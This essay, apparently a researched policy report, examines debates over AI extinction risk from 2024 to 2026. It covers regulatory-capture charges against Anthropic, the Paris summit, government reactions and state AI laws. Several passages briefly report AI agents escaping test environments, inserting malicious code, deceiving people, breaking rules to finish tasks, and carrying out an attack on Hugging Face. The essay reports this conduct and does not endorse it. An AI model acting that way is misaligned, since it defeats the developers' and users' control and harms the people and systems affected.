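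The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as a plot against competitors. It would most hurt companies that rely heavily on their own models for research, including Anthropic. Erickson says the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the wait applied only to the leaders, it could use up half to three-quarters of that lead with each generation. If it applied equally to everyone, it would do little to change who is ahead.

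The charge of regulatory capture is weak against a high threshold that exempts small and adapted models, and much stronger against a general licensing system. The laws that Anthropic had helped pass by early 2026, in California, New York and Illinois, mostly require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which costs far less than getting a licence.

### Was Coxon's resignation "orchestrated"?

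*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. There is evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his announcement. Erickson adds that the first three accounts to spread it belong to people who run groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. In 2022 Coxon also received a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor.

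In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) puts the scholarship at $20,159 and notes that Coxon received it before he joined OpenAI. Goertzel rejects the case for AI doom but believes that Coxon is sincere. He says Coxon already feared AI when he joined the companies, and that an organised movement helped him publicise his departure.

That would be a plan by activists, not by Anthropic. People who resign in protest often contact a journalist first, so the exclusive shows only that Coxon wanted publicity. Erickson also reports that 76% of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but this is even weaker evidence, because most users of X live outside the United States and the figure may be normal.

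The money Coxon gave up also counts against a company plot. He left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and Alexander estimates that this probably lost him millions of dollars. He had other earnings from the industry. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) reports that he spent nearly three years at OpenAI and then only six weeks at Anthropic, though other accounts say up to four months. But someone acting for Anthropic, or for his own profit, would have had good reason to wait the two months.

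The shared donors are harder to interpret, because their grants are consistent with two different motives. Investors in Anthropic do pay for some of the campaigning to regulate it. They may hope regulation will protect their investment, or they may have put money into both because they fear AI and want a careful company to build it.

### Alexander's three replies

Alexander considers all three versions of the corporate plot "clearly false". He argues first that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned. He cites the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers and points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who never belonged to a major AI company. By contrast, Yann LeCun, whose AI company is worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

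The survey shows that many outsiders are worried, which is enough to refute the claim that the companies invented the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" worried as insiders, because it didn't compare the two groups. The superforecasters are also outsiders, and they were much less worried than the AI experts.

Alexander's second argument is that the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped AI companies could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. The plan Sacks calls a bid for regulatory capture is therefore very similar to one Amodei supported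 years before he founded Anthropic.

This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, but not that everyone who gives the warnings is. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the proposal by asking how the company could raise more money and win. In November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Alexander's own evidence suggests that Brockman didn't always hold this view, though he may have changed his mind for good reasons.

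The third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events in Washington support this. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability", and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described how the president and Congress had been in no hurry to act on their warnings. Telling people that your product might kill them also invites a government to ban it or take it over. But companies sometimes try foolish things, so these reasons make a plot less likely without ruling it out.

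Together, the three replies seriously weaken the idea that the companies are pretending. They weaken Andreessen's theory much less, because in it the Baptists are sincere from the start and the danger is that the law they want will benefit someone else.

### What the critics stand to gain

The people who make the capture charge have financial interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups. If requiring audits and licences would help Anthropic by burdening smaller rivals, not requiring them helps those rivals' investors.

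The AI industry also spends money to influence regulation. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light national rules. The fund had $31 million left after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Everything-PR's *AI PACs Have a Comms Problem* (June 2026) counted over $23 million of spending by AI political funds in a single congressional primary. Anthropic has also promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on testing and job losses.

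Having no rules was less profitable than some AI executives had hoped. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Without a statute, companies have less paperwork, but they are also more exposed to sudden orders.

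### What a motive can prove

A speaker's motive affects how much we should rely on their word. Suppose you put the chance of some danger at 10%, and an expert with nothing to gain warns you about it. If such experts warn of 80% of real dangers and 20% of false ones, then by Bayes's rule your estimate should rise to about 31%. If experts who profit from your fear warn of 90% of real dangers and 60% of false ones, a warning from one of them should raise your estimate only to about 14%. If the expert would give the warning regardless of the facts, your estimate should stay at 10%.

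The estimate should not fall below 10%, because a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety. Reassurance from someone who invests in AI should be discounted in the same way. Testimony that costs the speaker money deserves more weight, which is why Coxon's lost shares matter. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Their choices show that they believe what they say, but they could still be wrong.

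An argument is different from testimony because anyone can check it. If Amodei says that AI agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, other researchers can run the experiment, and his shareholding has no effect on the result. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way. As Shendruk complained, it rests on the speaker's reputation alone. Amodei's 10–25% and Hubinger's 10% should therefore count for less, since both men work for Anthropic.

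Dropping every estimate from people who work for AI companies would leave most of the range intact. Hinton's 10–20% would remain, as would the surveyed academics' answers and the superforecasters' median, which was still high enough to justify the hypothetical $100 billion rule.

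## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

Governments met for three international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025. At the first they discussed how to prevent a catastrophe, but at the third, in Paris, they mostly discussed how to attract investment. Extinction was no longer on the agenda, so the Paris summit helps show which objections persuade politicians.

The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including France, signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced models. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) quotes its warnings of "catastrophic" harm and of "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024,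 16 companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their systems. But the South Korean hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion to the themes, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024).

### A new name and a new programme

France named its event the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, CSIS interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the minutes of a parliamentary hearing, lists the organisers' five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Sessions ran in parallel, so a delegate interested in jobs could miss the discussion of safety altogether. The agenda left out the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

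Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report had come out the month before the summit, with about 100 authors and the support of more than 30 countries, including France, as Wildeford notes in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended the summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. People who wanted to present work on security threats or companies' safety plans hastily arranged their own events in hotels around the city. The journalist Kevin Roose likewise found in *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) that talks on AI takeover had mostly moved to unofficial side events.

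### What Anne Bouverot said

Several accounts report that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI and the summit's chief organiser, dismissed existential risk as science fiction in her opening speech. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* attributes the phrase to her, and Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that delegates heard the idea from the opening address on.

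The sentence reporters quoted is milder. According to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), Bouverot said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI's applications. She did not mention extinction or any other risk in it. Roose reports that in the same speech she also criticised the "exaggerated fears" of people who focus on AI safety. Her critics combined the two phrases into a statement about existential risk.

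French officials had used the slogan for some time, and not only about extinction. In March 2024 Senator Stéphane Piednoir opened a hearing with Bouverot by asking for less science fiction and more action. His examples of fantasy were mass unemployment and a miracle cure that would bring magical growth (the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024)). In her introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot promised to "demystify" AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Five days before the summit she told French deputies that the more people try AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. In these cases the officials used "science fiction" to mean any vague idea of AI, hopeful or fearful.

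She had been more specific in an interview shortly before the summit. Asked about AI escaping human control, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today," and called the period of the Bletchley summit "a bit of a science fiction moment". The critics' paraphrase therefore seems to reflect her opinion fairly, though it isn't a quotation from the speech.

Her claim about the evidence is doubtful. The Safety Report that her own government had supported discussed scientific evidence of emerging risks, including the risk that AI could permanently evade human control. So some evidence exists, though it falls far short of proving that this will happen.

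Bouverot had also endorsed a more careful position. In *AI* (2024), the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which she co-chaired, concluded that no existing AI threatened humanity's survival. It called such threats hypothetical and said they could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy, but that they did "call for vigilance". The commission wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems, and it proposed a world AI organisation with power to set binding standards. The slogan, which resembled Fei-Fei Li's call for "science, not science fiction", conveyed little of that vigilance.

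### JD Vance's speech

The American vice president, JD Vance, spoke on the second day. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *Read*, The Spectator's transcript of the speech, Vance says the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a fast-growing industry. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the warning as a rebuke to his hosts. Vance also raised the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks made against Anthropic eight months later. Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit their people or the incumbent.

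Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the speech at length in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, replies that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all strongly opposed the relevant regulations, both privately and publicly. Readers can't check his claim about private opposition, but the public mood among executives in Paris supports him. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Roose thought the industry had realised that policymakers are easier to excite about AI when they aren't worried that it will kill them. If so, the companies expected to gain more from optimism than from fear, contrary to the assumption behind the capture charge.

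### The declaration and the two refusals

Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of signatories, lists priorities such as wider access to AI, innovation, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The statement contains nothing on extinction, loss of human control or weapons.

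Mowshowitz had attacked a leaked draft for ignoring even the earlier commitments. That complaint doesn't apply to the final version, but a government could comply fully with that version without doing anything about dangerous models.

Britain said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". These objections fit what Britain had wanted at Bletchley. But Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, found the refusal unexpected because the Bletchley declaration had gone in roughly the same direction. She called the two countries' absence "a slap in the face for French diplomacy". Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected that Britain simply didn't want to annoy the Americans.

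Washington's reasons are less clear. Observers widely guessed that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh also relays a report in The Times that American negotiators had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published declaration mentions the environment and the United Nations, but not existential risk. France had been playing down that subject since at least the previous summer, so American pressure was not necessarily the reason for its omission.

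### Competition and the missing probabilities

Nobody in these exchanges proposed a lower probability of extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published their case against using such estimates seven months earlier, but Bouverot, Macron and Vance relied on different arguments. Bouverot came closest to disputing a probability when she said there was no evidence of loss of control. Near the end of his speech, Vance referred to "things that could be conceived as dangerous, like AI", and argued that holding back would do harm whether or not the danger was real.

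Macron spoke about the AI race at the end of the first day. In the speech, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and said, "We are back in the race now." He said France had power to spare for data centres because it had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He promised to simplify regulations and to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral. He asked the investors to choose Europe and France for AI, and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

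Bouverot had likewise told the deputies that one clear aim of the summit was economic, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Her commission had warned that a country that stays out of a technological revolution risks decline and foreign domination. Its main example was China, where income per person was close to Britain's in the mid-17th century but a tenth of it by 1900.

The French government also suspected other countries of using talk of risk to gain an advantage, which is the capture objection applied to countries instead of companies. Under President Biden, the United States had required American providers of computing power to tell the government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission described this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. Pouget notes that the United States had imposed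 reporting requirements on its own AI companies too.

French companies also had influence. Cédric O, a former digital minister, co-founded Mistral, France's leading AI company, and Transformer presents the summit as a display of how close government and industry were. Companies that want fewer rules can capture a government, just as companies that want more rules can.

The timing suggests that competition mattered more than any new doubt about the evidence. Pouget had already written in July 2024 that France had "deprioritized" the risks discussed at Bletchley in favour of openness and innovation. That was before Donald Trump returned to office and before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model, reportedly built for a fraction of the usual cost. DeepSeek then made the race look winnable. Clément Delangue, the French-born head of Hugging Face, told Roose it had shown that "all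 countries can be part of A.I."

If the evidence had been the main issue, the organisers would have had good reason to put the Safety Report on the main stage for critics to challenge. Still, beliefs about the risk probably played some part. A president who thought there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would find it hard to spend a summit on data centres, so Macron presumably thought the danger was unlikely or far off. Calling it "science fiction" was a convenient way to express that view without defending a number.

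### Present harms without the competition

If talk of extinction crowds out present harms, removing it should make room for them. Paris supports this only in part.

The environment gained prominence at the summit. Milmo (2025) reports in *'Engine of inequality'* that Bouverot's opening speech called AI's current environmental path unsustainable, and governments discussed AI and energy together at a summit for the first time. Müller and Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, concluded in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that sustainability had entered international politics and was "there to stay". Work was also one of the summit's five themes, and the declaration promised a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

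Other present harms received less attention. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted", though these require "no flights of fancy". The declaration refers in general terms to human rights and gender equality but contains nothing specific on discriminatory software, fraud or sexual deepfakes. At the hearing before the summit, the deputy Sabrina Sebaihi asked what states would do together about racism and sexism in AI, citing wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition errors. An adviser from the foreign ministry answered briefly that the subject would come up at the summit and its side events, and that Europe took it very seriously. A participant concluded in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* that the summit had missed its chance to deal with global inequality.

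That same week the European Union moved to withdraw its planned directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The decision was a bigger loss for people who worry about present harms than for people who worry about extinction.

The comparison with Bletchley is rough, because American policy and the technology changed along with the agenda. But governments shifted their attention from extinction largely to investment, and only partly to the harms that critics said the focus on extinction had displaced. Axios describes an event that was supposed to tackle dangers "from job losses to climate impacts" but instead largely celebrated AI's potential. A government in a hurry to build data centres may see both rules against biased software and rules against dangerous models as delays.

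### Relief and dismay

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the result. He thinks policymakers at Bletchley had been embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a term that covered both those fears and ordinary security problems. He saw Paris as a chance to separate the two. He wanted governments to keep testing AI models for what he considers real risks: that they help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, spread disinformation or make cyberattacks much more powerful. He regretted that the United States and Britain hadn't signed, because their signatures would have confirmed that extinction was off the agenda.

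MacCarthy's position is more demanding than Vance's, since it requires governments to keep examining the most advanced models. But it is hard to tell where he draws the line between real and speculative risks. In 2024 Bouverot's commission thought AI made it no easier to produce a biological weapon than an online search did, so by its standards one of the risks MacCarthy calls real was also speculative. He never explains why the chance that an amateur will someday make such a weapon is urgent if a future loss of control is far-fetched.

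Critics of the summit differed mainly in tone. Dario Amodei thanked the French government, then called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for the next one to give priority to keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's risks, and its economic effects. The first is another argument for racing, so Amodei and Vance agreed on more than their dispute over safety suggests. Bengio said the science showed major risks on a timescale that should make world leaders take them much more seriously. MacCarthy recounts that Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley.

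Mowshowitz was the harshest critic, calling the event "coordination against AI Safety" and accusing Macron of selling out humanity for "thirty pieces of silver". He sometimes reads too much into what people said. For example, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the discussions "really useful" and mentioned both opportunities and risks, Mowshowitz compared him to someone politely screaming that the house is on fire. His evidence that the hosts cared mostly about money is much stronger, because Macron had said as much to the investors.

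### What followed

Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. MacCarthy approved because he thought the old name had misled people into suspecting that the institute worked on extinction risk. But he worried that the institute might now neglect bias in AI systems.

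The new name was a smaller change than it appeared. Ó hÉigeartaigh records that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The government announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside the new name, and the institute was still testing the company's most powerful models in 2026.

The companies' safety plans also outlasted the change of mood, and Mowshowitz thinks they will probably be the series' most concrete legacy. Every major Western developer had published one by the time of the summit. Microsoft's plan requires extra tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and rates a model as high-risk if, among other things, it can do several days' worth of varied human work on its own. Elon Musk's company xAI admitted in a draft that its plans for loss of control were "not fully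 developed". Companies were writing down how they would handle this danger just as the hosts in Paris left it off the programme. However, the plans are voluntary, and Mowshowitz notes that nothing would stop Microsoft's managers from bypassing theirs.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title. Macron told the delegates that the name had gone from "action" to "impact", but that the real name was simpler, "AI together" (Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*). Bouverot, also speaking there, presented the choice of India as a sign that AI belongs to the whole world and not to a few nations or corporations (Digital Watch's summary of her speech, *Building Trusted AI at Scale*, 2026).

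Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against trying to bring it back. He thought a summit covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms together would satisfy nobody, and that the countries able to build the most dangerous systems needed to discuss those systems separately. He expected the United States to accept narrow rules for a few advanced models more readily than broad regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mowshowitz both thought the politics could change again. Mowshowitz wrote that governments might reverse course "in quite a hurry", probably after a crisis and without much preparation. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a major security incident involving a powerful future model might make governments take the risks more seriously. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was roughly that kind of incident.

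## Which objections influenced governments and lawmakers

An objection's influence on lawmaking can have little to do with its merit. Three signs suggest that an objection has had influence: an official gives it as a reason for a decision, lawmakers revise a draft law to address it, or the people it criticises come to accept it. None of these is proof, because officials sometimes give reasons that had little to do with their decision, and lawmakers often change a clause for several reasons at once.

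The first sign of which objections influenced governments may come from September 2026, when the White House, the Pentagon and the European Commission all responded to the same extinction warning within a few days.

### From Coxon's post to Trump's "hoax"

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that its developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger endorsed the post and added his own estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other researchers also backed Coxon. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees of AI companies were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent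 progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, but it gave governments little to act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, released no documents and proposed no law.

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first to react, calling on senators to meet about the danger, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). His call came just after Anthropic's researchers had put the odds of extinction in double digits, and it was the closest any official came that week to acting on such an estimate. But Sanders was already sponsoring a bill to halt the development of advanced AI, so the estimate can't have changed his position much.

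Two members of the administration responded on Thursday to a warning from Anthropic's staff. One of them, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work and destroy humanity. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could limit the harm. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that Michael had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain and Anthropic sued. He was therefore not a neutral judge of the warning, though the dispute doesn't make his remark wrong.

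When asked the same day whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing the AI race to China, and estimated that the United States was about a year ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

His answer contains two arguments. One is that the danger isn't real. The other is that an American slowdown does little good if China builds the same system anyway, which could persuade even someone with a high p(doom). But Trump's own figure of a one-year American lead weakens this second argument. Dario Amodei later proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, which would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that lead. American companies could therefore wait a few times without losing it, even if their Chinese rivals never waited.

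Amodei called for a slowdown that Saturday, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. On Sunday Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026)). On Monday he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigation into his first campaign's ties with Russia. He added that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president (Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026)).

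Trump also said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had promised not to obstruct AI. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's security and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a threat to its infrastructure. The warning suggests that Beijing was less relaxed about AI than Trump claimed, but it isn't evidence that China would slow down, because the minister was complaining mainly about foreign AI.

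David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent present harms, but it can't deter extinction, which would leave nobody alive to sue. It also works badly for lesser catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so damages for 100,000 deaths would use up the entire worth of a $1 trillion company.

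Trump and Sacks also disagreed about who would gain from regulation. Sacks had argued for a year that safety rules would help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. Trump asked why AI companies wanted rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump is right, the companies have no financial motive to seek such rules, which undercuts the charge of regulatory capture.

### Europe asks for global rules

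The European Commission took the opposite side. On 11 September its vice-president for technology and security, Henna Virkkunen, called for global rules on AI's risks (*AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı*, Sabah, 2026, citing Politico). Five days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it would bring the AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

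Virkkunen explained her reasons more fully at a conference that autumn. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she pointed to AI agents that over the summer had escaped from their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She also argued that regulation helps innovation by making people trust the technology. Her case depended on incidents that anyone could investigate rather than on Hubinger's 10% estimate.

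Unlike the forecasters, Trump, Michael and Virkkunen did not argue over how high the probability was. Trump and Michael dismissed the danger, while Virkkunen asked for rules. The Paris summit had left loss of control off its programme only a year and a half earlier. The incidents since then are the most obvious explanation for the change in Europe, and they seem to have frightened the public as well. Forlini thinks the attack on Hugging Face helped Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones.

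### What the same administration did in June

Three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, his administration had taken two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market.

In June 2026 he signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the federal government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Scribner reports that Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards, and both models were back by 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare published an analysis calling the result a licensing system in practice.

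Neither measure depended on a probability of extinction. Export controls protect national security and foreign policy, so a government can use them without taking a view on whether AI will kill everyone. Mythos could return after Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests that officials were worried about misuse, such as hacking. In September, Trump said he had stopped AI "people", including Amodei, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

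"Potentially bad" is a precautionary reason, and critics of p(doom) say a government must justify such reasons with particular care. The order against Anthropic also bypassed ordinary lawmaking, so it needs even more justification under Kapoor and Narayanan's sliding scale. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't judge how it decided which models were safe.

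The officials who dismissed extinction were evidently willing to restrict AI when they saw a threat to security. They objected to permanent rules that would also bind the government, and Trump's remark that a smart president is the only guardrail fits that objection well.

### How state laws define a catastrophe

The first of California's two attempts to regulate the largest AI models, SB 1047, would have required developers to prepare safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

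A year later he signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Bill | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Outcome |
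|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "mass casualties", with no number | at least $500 million | vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | signed in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | at least 100 people killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | signed in 2025 after amendments |

SB 53 counts these losses only if they arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. An incident of this kind that killed 51 people would qualify, as would one that caused extinction.

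Supporters and critics of p(doom) can vote for the same law if it uses a definition like this. A legislator who thinks extinction is impossible may still believe that an AI-assisted cyberattack could cost $1 billion. The definition also leaves out most of the present harms that critics want governments to deal with. For example, biased software might unfairly deny loans to thousands of people, but other laws have to cover this because it would be many small injuries rather than one incident.

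SB 53 still requires a judgement about probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, and someone has to decide what that means before anything goes wrong. Legislators didn't have to choose a number because the wording leaves the judgement to companies and, if there is a dispute, to the courts.

Regulators use probabilities when they can calculate them. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should have a probability of around one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have tested the parts and know how often each fails. Nobody has equivalent data for the ways an AI might escape human control.

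Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, five months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, and the bill already defined harm by casualties and damage, so the essay doesn't explain why these laws omit extinction estimates. Legislators probably never considered using p(doom). A statute needs terms that a court can apply, and no court could establish whether a model had raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 11%.

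The related demand for better evidence did influence the text of SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li to advise him. Rishi Bommasani, who argued in *Science* that year for evidence-based AI policy, was a lead writer of the group's report. The group recommended that the state begin by requiring companies to disclose more, and Wiener then revised SB 53 to follow the recommendations.

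### The bills and company plans of autumn 2026

Congress had several bills to consider that autumn. Scribner's list includes the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act and a proposed ban on superintelligence. 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), a Chinese version of a CNBC report, describes two others in more detail. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced in July, would create a framework for overseeing the deployment of advanced models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt the development of advanced AI until the federal government has safety rules.

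As described, the bills, like the state laws, apply to a type of system or to something it does, and none of them uses a probability as the trigger. Even Sanders and Casar would end their halt when rules exist, whatever anyone's p(doom) is by then. Trahan's argument for acting was similar to Virkkunen's. She said that safety researchers were resigning and powerful models were breaking out of laboratories while companies raced ahead.

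The titles also show that the science-fiction objection has done little to restrain Congress. A legislator who feared ridicule would be unlikely to put "rogue AI" or "superintelligence" in a bill's title. CNBC noted that some Republicans had joined Democrats in supporting stronger oversight, even though the president, a Republican, was calling the danger a hoax.

The companies' proposals don't depend on extinction estimates either. Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei's September essay was vague about what governments should do. The essay's most concrete recommendation was to place outside auditors inside the companies. His November plan would add legal requirements that depend on a model's size, its test results and the date.

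Olson thinks the proposals don't match the fear behind them. If Amodei really agreed with Coxon, she argues, he would stop research on AI systems that build their own successors. She cites the biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the results. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives might justify a complete halt. Amodei could answer that a company that stops alone only lets its rivals take the lead. But a 25% risk would be a strange basis for his plan, so the plan probably reflects what he thinks governments and competitors will accept.

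On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability, raise the limits over time, and let a company pass one only after it shows that its safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web, they suggested setting the limits with a different kind of number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

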